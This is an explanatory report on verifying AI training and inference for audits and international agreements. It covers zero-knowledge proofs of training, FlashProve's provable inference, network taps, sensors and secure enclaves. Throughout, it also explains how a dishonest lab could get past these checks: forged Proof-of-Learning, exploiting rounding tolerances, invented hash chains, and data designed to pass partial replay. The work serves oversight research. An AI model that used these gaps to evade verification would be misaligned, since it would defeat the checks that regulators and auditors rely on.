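
1. The lab commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training program, including its settings.
2. A fixed rule selects the batches. If the rule uses a public random seed, the auditor can work out which records go into each batch. The lab can also keep the selection secret and prove only that every record belongs to the committed dataset.
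3. For each training step, the lab writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. They cover the model's prediction, its error, the gradient and the new weights. The lab then proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations.
4. The lab chains the steps. Each proof includes a hash of the weights before the step and another of the weights after it, and the lab merges the proofs until one remains.
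5. The auditor checks this last proof against the commitments.

The chain rules out undeclared training. If the lab secretly updated the model between steps 50 and 51, the weights at the start of step 51 would not match those at the end of step 50, and the proof would fail. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* reports a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that an auditor can check in under 200 milliseconds.

These proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so the equations use whole numbers instead of decimals. The lab multiplies each decimal by a fixed scale and rounds the result. At a scale of 1,000, for example, 0.25 becomes 250.

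### Checking a matrix product without seeing it

Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication. A method called sumcheck, which dates from the early 1990s, lets an auditor check a product without calculating it. Suppose a lab has committed to three small matrices and claims that C is the product of A and B:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
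| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The auditor cannot see any of these numbers. The check works as follows:

1. The auditor picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. The lab uses the 2 to blend the rows of A, taking −1 times the first row plus 2 times the second, which gives (5, 6). It uses the 3 to blend the columns of B, taking −2 times the first column plus 3 times the second, which gives (8, 10).
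2. The lab blends both the rows and the columns of C in the same way, which gives 100. It proves from its commitment to C that this number is right. If C really is the product, 100 must equal 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, and it does.
3. To prove that sum, the lab sends the polynomial g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X². Its value at 0 is the first term of the sum, 40, and its value at 1 is the second, 60. The auditor confirms that they add up to 100.
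4. The auditor picks another random number, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 112. The lab then proves from its commitments that the blends of A and B at that point are 8 and 14, and the auditor confirms that 8 × 14 = 112.

If the last entry of C were 51 instead of 50, the blend of C would be 106, and the lab would need a different polynomial, with values at 0 and 1 that add up to 106. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points. Real systems can draw the random number from about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities, so the lab would have almost no chance of passing the last step.

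Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes only 12 rounds. The version above leaks a few blended numbers to the auditor, which full zero-knowledge systems hide with random masks. The lab can also replace the auditor's random choices with hashes of everything it has sent so far, then publish the proof for anyone to check.

Sumcheck saves work for the auditor but not for the lab, which has to go through all the numbers and also commit to them.

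### Why rounding and non-linear functions cost extra

Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so the lab has to divide and round after each multiplication. Division has no direct equivalent in arithmetic with remainders. To prove that 7 divided by 4 rounds down to 1, the lab supplies the remainder, 3, and shows that 7 = 4 × 1 + 3.

A wrong answer can satisfy that equation. If the system calculated with remainders after division by 101, then 4 × 27 = 108 would count as 7, and the lab could claim that 7 divided by 4 is 27. The proof must therefore also show that each number lies within an allowed range, which takes extra computation. Melissaris and colleagues report that earlier proofs of training and of model outputs had gaps of this kind, which could let a cheating provider pass off a model that it had not trained as claimed. Their system used range checks throughout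 to close these gaps, and it was still three to six times as fast as the closest earlier one on a simpler type of model that both could handle.

Exponentials and other non-linear functions need a different technique, called a lookup. The lab and the auditor agree on a public table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the lab proves that every pair it used is in the table. For instance, suppose each table entry is a single number and the lab used the entries 5, 5 and 9. Then for any number β,

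1/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 9) = 2/(β + 5) + 1/(β + 9)

The left side has one fraction for every value the lab used, and the right side has one for each table entry used, multiplied by the number of times the lab used that entry. If the lab had used a 6 that was not in the table, the two sides would differ for almost every β, so a check at a randomly chosen β would almost certainly fail.

Tables can become too large to handle. To avoid this when proving softmax, a function built from exponentials that language models use to turn scores into proportions, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, splits each input into five parts and uses a table of 65,536 entries for each. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Softmax is still slow to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured proofs for four models with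 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time. The main matrix products outside the attention mechanism took only 4 to 6 seconds, out of totals of 41 to 59 seconds.

### ZkAudit: prove the training, then answer questions

An auditor rarely wants to know only that a lab ran its program correctly. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, therefore designed ZkAudit in two parts. The first is a proof of training:

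1. The lab commits to every training example, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the examples. This prevents the lab from choosing an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The lab trains from random weights or a public pre-trained model, and proves the updates one batch at a time.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

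In the second part, an outsider sends a question written as a program that takes the data and weights as input. The lab runs the program privately and publishes the answer, with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the committed data and weights. One proof of training can support many questions, including ones nobody had thought of when the lab trained the model.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on versions of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a small film recommender. Proving a training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Each extra binary digit of precision roughly doubled the time. The proof was 9 kilobytes long and took about 10 milliseconds to check.

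They also priced several audits at the cloud computing rates of the time:

| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system rank a film lower than it should? (to within 5 percentage points) | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Does any training image closely resemble a copyright holder's image? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
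| What is the demographic make-up of the training data? | The same photographs, as a stand-in | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

The last audit is expensive because the lab has to train the model twice and prove both runs. The prices of complete training proofs are estimates, because Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the full training but did not prove all of it. They point out that even $8,456 is 0.07% of the average cost of auditing the accounts of a company in the S&P 500. That comparison makes the method look more affordable than it would be for today's large language models, which have thousands of times as many weights as MobileNet.

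The copyright audit shows how a lab could prove that it excluded a work. The proof of training establishes that the weights came only from the starting model and the committed examples, and the audit then compares every example with the protected work. Because the audit uses numerical descriptions of the images' content, it can catch altered copies, provided the two sides agree on how similar two images must be to count as a match.

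Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge two major limits of ZkAudit, which does not protect against poisoned training data and reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. They add that a complete audit would need separate evidence that the data are valid and that the lab prepared them correctly. If training starts from a public pre-trained model, the proof does not cover the data used to train that model. Each answer also reveals some information, so a lab might refuse a question whose answer would reveal too much.

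The tested version of the cryptography also relies on public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together. It is secure as long as at least one of them was honest.

### Proving facts about the data

A proof of training does not check whether the committed data is authentic. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, state that their own work and earlier proofs of training assume someone else ensures this. In the example of the 100,000 medical comparisons, a proof could establish that the lab fine-tuned its model on those comparisons and nothing else, even if students had made all of them.

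Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* that labs should be able to demonstrate the make-up of a dataset without revealing its records. They were responding to draft regulations that would require developers to show, for example, that training data reflect the diversity of the population.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning* includes a similar check on the data that training actually used. Each record carries labels, such as its source or language, and the lab keeps hidden counts of how often it used records with each label. It then proves that every pass through the data stayed within agreed quotas. A lab could use this to show that no hospital supplied more than a fifth of its medical comparisons. But the proof relies on the labels without checking that they are true.

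*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses the source of the data directly. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of each dataset that includes a commitment to its contents. A company fine-tunes a language model on the data and commits to the difference between the old and new weights. The company then derives a list of numbers from secret values linked to the signed description, multiplies the weight differences by these numbers and adds up the results. Whenever the model answers a question, the company proves that the signature is valid and that it did this calculation correctly.

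ZKPROV's proof takes less than a second for some models because it skips the training steps. Namazi and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the authorised data. That seems too strong, because the calculation works for any set of weight differences, however the company produced them. The proof shows that the company holds a validly signed description and has tied it to a particular model, but it does not seem to rule out training on something else. ZKPROV also assumes that the authority is honest, so a hospital could defeat it by signing the students' comparisons as the work of doctors.

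### From a thousand weights to billions

Proofs of training began with very simple models. In 2023, Policharla and six co-authors, led by Sanjam Garg, published the first formal definition of a zero-knowledge proof of training. They found that general-purpose proof systems would be extremely slow, so they built a special one for logistic regression, a formula that weighs its inputs to predict yes or no. In February 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Kaizen proves the steps in training a neural network. In August 2025, VeriLoRA extended such proofs to language models with up to 13 billion weights.

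The table shows how the scale has grown. The systems ran on different machines and prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Year | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policharla and co-authors | 2023 | Training of a logistic regression | About 1,000 | 600 s | 30 s |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 2024 | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
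| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | 2024 | A training step on one image | 3.5 million | Up to 328 s | 0.01 s |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | 2025 | A fine-tuning step on one example | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* | 2025 | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s for the final proof |

Most of these systems also need time to make commitments. For logistic regression this took 3,690 seconds, about six times as long as the proof.

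Scaling these proofs to billions of weights depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only some small matrices added to them. The proof still has to cover the calculation through the whole model, but because the frozen weights never change, the lab can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. Xia and colleagues measured the benefit on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving values from the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the training text was 64 or 2,048 tokens long, while the equivalent work for the intermediate results grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

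A complete fine-tuning run still takes a long time to prove. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove each step for its slowest model, so 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours. Making the commitments took up to 554 seconds more, so the total could approach 223 hours if the lab had to repeat all of them at every step. Each step also covers only one training example. At 250 seconds each, going once through 100,000 examples, the number of medical comparisons, would take 289 days on one chip. The lab could finish sooner by saving the record of each step and proving many steps at once on different chips, but the total computation would not decrease. Pre-training is much larger still. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that recent studies of AI governance describe such proofs as promising but currently impractical for the largest models.

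Memory can also be a barrier. During a single step on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocated about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The step fit on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handled one layer at a time. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-weight model and a text of 2,048 tokens, the step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

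Xia and colleagues also found that checking took longer than Liao and colleagues had reported. Liao's team reported less than four seconds for every model, under 2% of the proving time, while Xia's team measured between 14% and 31%. The two teams share a member, so unfair testing by a rival probably doesn't explain the difference.

Proofs can also cover a particular feature of the training procedure, such as differential privacy, which outside tests cannot guarantee. In *VERIDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), the lab proves at every step that it limited the influence of each record and added the promised random noise. An auditor can check a proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues report that the largest network in the *VERIDP* tests had 11.2 million weights, and they identify memory as the main limit.

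### Proofs about the finished model

The computation needed to prove every training step grows with the length of training. Several teams have tried to avoid this by proving a property of the final weights instead.

For some models, a proof can establish that the training was correct by checking the finished model against the committed data. Melissaris and colleagues do this for XGBoost, a widely used program that makes predictions from many small decision trees. Their proof checks that each branch in the finished trees is the one that XGBoost would have chosen from that data. It can check the trees in parallel, although XGBoost has to build them one after another.

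*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a lab to prove that its weights are close to an optimum, meaning the best possible fit to the committed data, without proving how it reached them. This suits models such as logistic regression, which can have a single best fit. A large neural network can fit the same data about equally well with many different sets of weights, so there is no single optimum to compare its weights with.

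In 2026, Tan and colleagues used a measure of model quality that also works for neural networks. They repeatedly made small changes to the weights and measured how much the model's error on its training data rose. Models whose error stays low tend to do better on new data. For VGG-11, an image classifier, proving the result of this measurement took 89 minutes, while they estimated that proving all the training steps would take 118,671 hours, or about 13 and a half years. The shorter proof is evidence that the model is sound, but it doesn't show that the lab followed a particular procedure.

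The name zkLLMPoT, from a paper published in October 2026, stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the procedure proves a model's score on test text. The lab and the auditor first agree on how to score the model, for example by its average error in predicting the next token. The lab then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the lab cannot adjust the model to suit it. Finally, the lab calculates the score and proves that it is correct.

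zkLLMPoT proves how a committed model scores on the auditor's text, but not how the lab trained it. Liang and colleagues state that their proof leaves out the training steps. Two models trained on entirely different data could both pass, even if only one lab had used pirated books. zkLLMPoT is therefore closer to proofs that a model produced a certain answer than to proofs of training.

It is fast for the same reason. For a text of 512 tokens, the estimated proving time was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training had lasted. Liang and colleagues conclude from these times that their system is more efficient than the older Kaizen and ZkAudit, but they are comparing zkLLMPoT's proof of a single evaluation with proofs of training steps. The times are also sums of separate measurements on artificial numbers,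 with some values interpolated, rather than timings of a complete proof.

zkLLMPoT could still help an auditor who wants to test a secret model for traces of its training data. A lab could falsify the token probabilities that such tests need if it supplied them through an API. With zkLLMPoT, it could prove that they came from the committed weights, though this would not make a high score any easier to interpret.

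### Is the proved computation the one the lab ran?

Labs train large models with floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and a movable decimal point, but the proofs cover a version of the calculation that uses scaled whole numbers. The two versions give slightly different results, and the differences can add up over many steps. A lab that trained in the usual way and then proved the whole-number version would have a valid proof, but for a slightly different model from the one it uses.

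Melissaris and colleagues call floating-point arithmetic "doubly problematic" for proofs of training. It does not fit the arithmetic of the proof systems, and it can give different answers on different machines, so there is no single correct record to check. Exact whole-number arithmetic solves both problems, so an auditor checking the proof does not have to allow for differences between machines.

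The simplest way to close the gap is for the lab to train in whole numbers and deploy the resulting model. The teams that have tested this report only a small loss of quality. Melissaris and colleagues found that the accuracy of their whole-number version of XGBoost stayed within 1% of the standard version's. In ZkAudit's tests, whole-number training lowered accuracy from 39.0% to 38.5% on pictures of skin diseases, from 80.4% to 79.7% on flowers and from 50.4% to 49.8% on cars.

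These results depended on careful rounding. Training changes weights by tiny amounts, which crude rounding can erase. For example, if numbers are stored in whole thousandths, a gradient of 0.03 multiplied by a learning rate of 0.01 gives 0.0003, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded every division in existing image classifiers down instead of to the nearest whole number, accuracy fell by 10 to 11 percentage points.

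There is less evidence for language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* reports that its approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. It suggests using 12 to 16 binary digits after the point and says that larger models may need 20. Its method also accepts an update if every number is within a set tolerance of the exact result. The tolerance makes the proof easier to produce, but a dishonest lab might exploit the permitted error, as forgers did with Proof-of-Learning.

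Liang and colleagues avoid floating-point numbers by proving the score of a whole-number copy of the weights. If the lab serves the original weights to its customers, the proof applies to a close copy of the model they use. Xia and colleagues suggest that labs could choose a number format with proofs in mind. If a lab used whole numbers small enough for the proof system to handle exactly, the chips that run the model could also produce the values needed for the proof. Xia and colleagues list such formats among the open problems, along with shared benchmarks that would let outsiders compare the resources different proof systems need.

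## Could such proofs cover the largest training runs?

The largest AI training runs use thousands of chips for months, and researchers have doubted that zero-knowledge proofs would work for them. Shavit wrote in 2023 that the technique could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimated in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the overhead of such proofs would be about 500,000 times the cost of training, and expected the proofs to reveal the model's architecture. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

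Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that existing systems can't cover the largest training runs, because those systems prove every operation and replace the floating-point numbers used in training with whole numbers. They argue that a different design, which nobody has built in full, could cover a large pre-training run and add only 2% to 10% to its cost.

### Proving a sample of the work

The design is for dense models, which use all their weights to process every token. It has five stages:

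1. Before training, the lab publishes one hash that fixes its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The lab carries out one training step on them and proves that it followed the description, which ties the published hash to work on real chips.
3. During training, the lab hashes six sets of intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. It publishes the hashes in a chain, so that it can't replace one later.
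4. Network taps, which are devices that the auditor owns and installs, copy and hash the data passing between the lab's machines.
5. Once the lab has fixed a stretch of the chain, the auditor picks a step and a few thousand random numbers from its intermediate results. The lab reloads the weights from that step, repeats the calculation on its own chips, and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.

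Without the taps, all the evidence would come from the lab, which could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. Network cards with signed software could replace the taps and would be easier to install, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider them weaker against a cheater with large resources.

Most of the reduction in work comes from checking only a sample of each matrix's entries. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and the auditor would check 4,605 of them, which cuts the work by a factor of about 22,000. Equations designed for this kind of arithmetic cut it by another factor of about 11. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of that size will miss all of them only about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if one entry in a million is wrong, the sample will miss all the errors 99.5% of the time. The auditor also checks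 only some of the training steps, so the design, like replay, can miss small amounts of undeclared data.

The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks that these parts follow the standard rules for multiplying, adding and rounding. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

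A lab could also commit to limits before training, such as a maximum amount of computation, no reinforcement learning, or a maximum share of data that a public classifier flags. For a limit on computation, each proof would include a running total of computation, which must stay below the maximum. For a limit on data, the lab would run the classifier on a random sample of records inside the proof. Under the proposal's statistical bound, a sample of 10,000 records would show with 95% confidence that the true share is no more than about 1.2 percentage points above the share in the sample. Sampling could support a claim that a dataset contains little violent material, but not that it leaves out a particular book.

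### Where the estimates come from

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their figures on a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips.

| Addition to training | Estimated overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Results for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips |
| Hashing the intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Expected speed of an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
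| Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps | Under 0.1% | 100 copies of about 810 gigabytes, or 81 terabytes |

On a $100 million run, these additions would cost $2 million to $10 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proofs themselves to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

None of these totals was measured on the largest training runs, and the largest item could turn out much higher. When Xia and colleagues made the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model exactly repeatable for their replay audits, it ran 13% to 50% slower. Large runs often split a single matrix calculation between chips in the same machine, and current methods of making this step repeatable cut the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. The 2% to 10% estimate leaves out that loss, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid with new software.

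The storage figure is calculated correctly, but it covers only the latest 100 steps. Keeping the weights from every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes. To answer questions about older steps, a lab would have to replay them from saved checkpoints, which again requires exactly repeatable arithmetic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. Their schedule depends on progress on thirteen open problems, three of which they consider critical. The first is to build a fast, repeatable version of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. The second is to match the traffic that a tap captures to the numbers in the model. The third and riskiest is to produce a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation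 of gradients, for a model with at least a million weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof. In 2024, however, Kaizen proved training steps for a network with 10.1 million weights. Kaizen used whole numbers, so their claim seems to hold only for floating-point arithmetic. They acknowledge that they would have to redesign the whole protocol if such a proof turned out to be impossible.

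Even a finished version would leave out several common kinds of training:

- reinforcement learning
- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token
- runs spread over several data centres.

The taps would also miss traffic between chips inside the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think all four could be added to the design without replacing it, but they also say that frontier models increasingly depend on the first two. Faulty chips also sometimes give wrong answers without warning, and the auditor would need a way to tell these errors from cheating.

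### What Anthropic measured for a finished model

Proofs are further advanced for inference (running a finished model). In 2024, one system took about an hour to prove an answer from a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, and another took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights.

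Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to confirm which model answered them. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then sends each answer with a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

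*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a single Nvidia H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times when the comparison system was at its heaviest load. Before FlashProve, just one system had proved output from Maverick, and it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

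Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, and FlashProve's computation grows with the number used. A dense model of the same total size would therefore take far longer. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the tests used a quantised copy of Maverick, with weights rounded to 4 bits each. The ordinary system in the comparison ran an 8-bit copy on eight chips, so the ratio does not compare identical models.

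Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, which is short for a document and very short for an AI agent's work. The top speed also depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. Proving a single request on its own runs at about 17 tokens a second.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Pogorelec notes that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly, and that the team did not formally verify the program that produces the proofs. A mismatch in the checking program could be the most serious, because it might lead an auditor to accept a false proof. To guard against this, the team wrote a second, slower checker in Lean, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof.

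A FlashProve proof could show that the model in use is the one a verified training run produced, but the proof itself gives no evidence about how the lab trained the committed weights.

### Why training is harder to prove

If a lab could prove training at FlashProve's overhead, a full proof of a $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion. That is thousands of times less than the older estimate implies, but still more than any company would pay. The real overhead would probably be higher, because training is harder to prove than inference.

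Inference passes text through the model in one direction. A training step does the same, then works backwards through every layer to calculate gradients and updates the weights. A proof of training has to cover all three parts.

FlashProve also benefits from weights that never change. Committing to Maverick's weights takes about 39 minutes, and the provider can reuse that commitment for roughly 16 million requests. Pre-training changes every weight at every step, so each commitment would be out of date one step later. At 39 minutes each, a million new commitments would take about 74 years. A practical system would need to update commitments much faster or check only some of the steps.

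Precision also matters more in training than in inference. A provider can round a finished model's weights to 4 bits and serve the rounded copy, so the proof and the product can use the same simple numbers. Rounding this way during training could erase small updates to the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept whole-number approximations for inference but not for training, where the purpose is to show that the chips performed a particular series of operations.

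Finally, an auditor who wants to rule out undeclared data needs evidence that covers the whole training run, whereas a customer can check one answer without knowing anything about the others. No existing proof system handles a run divided among thousands of chips.

### Watching the data centre from outside

A proof covers only the runs that a lab declares, so Baker and colleagues say an inspector has to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips were as described and that there were no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. Their scheme considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would not cover a short fine-tuning run.

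They propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One relies on security features inside the chips, though *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as typically unsuited to training the most powerful models. Two use separate devices that engineers could attach to existing chips:

- Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips, and software would look for differences from the declared work.
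- Analog sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work on a small, physically secured cluster, then check whether all the declared jobs add up to the activity that the sensors recorded.

The sensors could reveal that a data centre had done more work than its owner declared, but not what the extra work was. A tap collects more detail but also has access to more secrets, so both sides would have to inspect it and limit what it could send out.

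The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. Countries could start using these fairly soon because they have done similar things before and need little new technology. It is uncertain how well these layers would work, since a small, loyal group might keep a secret or lie convincingly in interviews.

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. They still expect that a determined cheater could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Engineers have to design or identify suitable taps, write software that infers from the traffic what a cluster was doing, and build secure clusters and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. A cheater could also design data and code to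 pass a partial replay, a weakness that forgers found in Proof-of-Learning, so researchers need tests to detect this.

### Inference first, or training as well?

Much of this work anticipates an agreement between countries, above all the United States and China, to slow or pause the development of more powerful AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that reaching such an agreement may depend on each government being able to tell whether the others are complying. People planning for an agreement disagree about what to build first.

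*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two kinds of verification. Inference-only verification would show that monitored chips only run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification would check that each run stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on computation. Lui says training verification is arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue. She reports growing interest in starting with inference-only verification, and cites the plan AI 2040, which would add verified training later.

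Speed is a large part of the case for starting with inference. Inspectors would not need to understand a training run if they could make training impossible on the chips they monitor. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests several ways to do this. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a lab would lose any newly trained weights before it could copy them elsewhere. Another is to recompute the models' outputs and confirm that they match, which would leave less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden messages. A lab could not use so little traffic to smuggle out the large numbers of practice answers that a model must produce for reinforcement learning.

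According to the post, such measures might take about a year to put in place. Labs would then need, at a guess, at least another year to find training methods that worked around them, unless AI greatly accelerated the research. That would give governments two years in total to develop something better.

These measures are untested at scale, and wiping memory may be harder than it sounds. In an initial test, the engineering firm Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe one rack of servers and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. One suggested remedy is to keep storage drives out of the racks.

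Lui does not want to move straight to verifying training. She supports work on inference-only verification but objects to staking most of the available technical and political effort on it. Her argument has some force because a country that could verify only inference would have to forbid all training on monitored chips, including harmless projects, and governments might refuse an agreement that strict or abandon it early.

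AI progress may also continue after training stops. AI models can do AI research through ordinary inference, and Lifland argues that inspectors would need to confirm that a company was not using its publicly available models, or another company's, for this purpose. He also warns that if an agreement delays training runs but not research on better methods, the unused improvements will accumulate. Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, or other countries could steal the improvements in the meantime. Neither a check on inference nor a limit on the size of training runs would detect a new idea, so both options have this problem.

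Forecasts of when the technology could be ready also differ. *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which American and Chinese inspectors would monitor each other's data centres and account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. It forecasts that the monitoring technology will take one to two years to develop. Its author had recommended grants to organisations developing that technology. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast 36 months just for a proof of concept covering one kind of training. Even on the shorter forecast, a treaty signed today would have to start without the technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to reopen.

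Researchers also disagree about how much detail an inspector needs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see limits on total computation as the most immediate use of their proofs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only such totals, or the split of computing power between training and inference, would probably not be enough. Two runs of equal size can produce very different models, depending on the data and the method.

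If inference-only verification came first, it could confirm that a company was running an approved model and had not trained it further, but auditors would learn nothing about the data used to train the original model. That evidence would have to wait for training verification, which would cover only models whose training began after the system was in place.

Network taps and secure clusters could check either kind of work, and both options require a reliable count of the chips each country owns. Lifland thinks nearly every proposal to slow AI, short of switching the chips off, requires an account of how companies use their computing power, because a cheater could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

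## Can secure hardware vouch for a training run?

A secure enclave can support the same kinds of claim as a zero-knowledge proof of training, with a small fraction of the computation. The lab trains inside a protected part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of which program ran, on which data, and which weights came out. In a 2026 test on eight linked chips, this protection usually slowed training by 10% to 13%. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and assume that the lab cannot break into the device, which may be in the lab's own building.

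### How a chip signs for its code

Engineers call secure enclaves trusted execution environments, or TEEs. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while the newer SEV-SNP from AMD and TDX from Intel protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the features they have in common. If a lab fine-tuned its medical model on the 100,000 doctors' comparisons inside an enclave, the check would work as follows:

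1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into each chip and issues certificates for the keys that the chip uses to sign reports.
2. When the lab starts the enclave, the chip hashes the software that it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The chip encrypts what the enclave keeps in main memory. No software can read the encryption key, so staff who control the rest of the machine see only scrambled data.
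4. The auditor sends a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the version of its own internal software.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of code that the auditor has reviewed.

The random number stops the lab from presenting an old report as a new one. The version number lets the auditor reject chips whose internal software has known flaws.

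Step 5 can fail even if the chip works correctly. The auditor reviews source code, but the chip measures the finished program built from it, and small differences in the build process often change the hash. So the auditor needs a build that anyone can repeat exactly, or has to trust whoever built the program. The measurement must also cover every setting that affects the result. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem when it audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service. If the measurement leaves out a setting that specifies where the training data is stored, a lab could change the data without changing the measurement.

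An enclave can hide the data and weights from the auditor, but the auditor must still see the training code to review it. A lab may consider that code a trade secret too, and it is unclear how much of it the lab can hide before the review becomes worthless.

### Tying the data to the weights

A basic report identifies the software that the enclave loaded but not what the software did afterwards. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, extend the report to cover training. Their program reads the dataset, the model's design and the training settings into the enclave and hashes them. It then trains the model, hashes the resulting weights and places the hashes under the chip's signature. In simplified notation, the signed statement is

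Sign("proof of training", h(D), h(A), h(T), h(M)), where M = Train(D, A, T)

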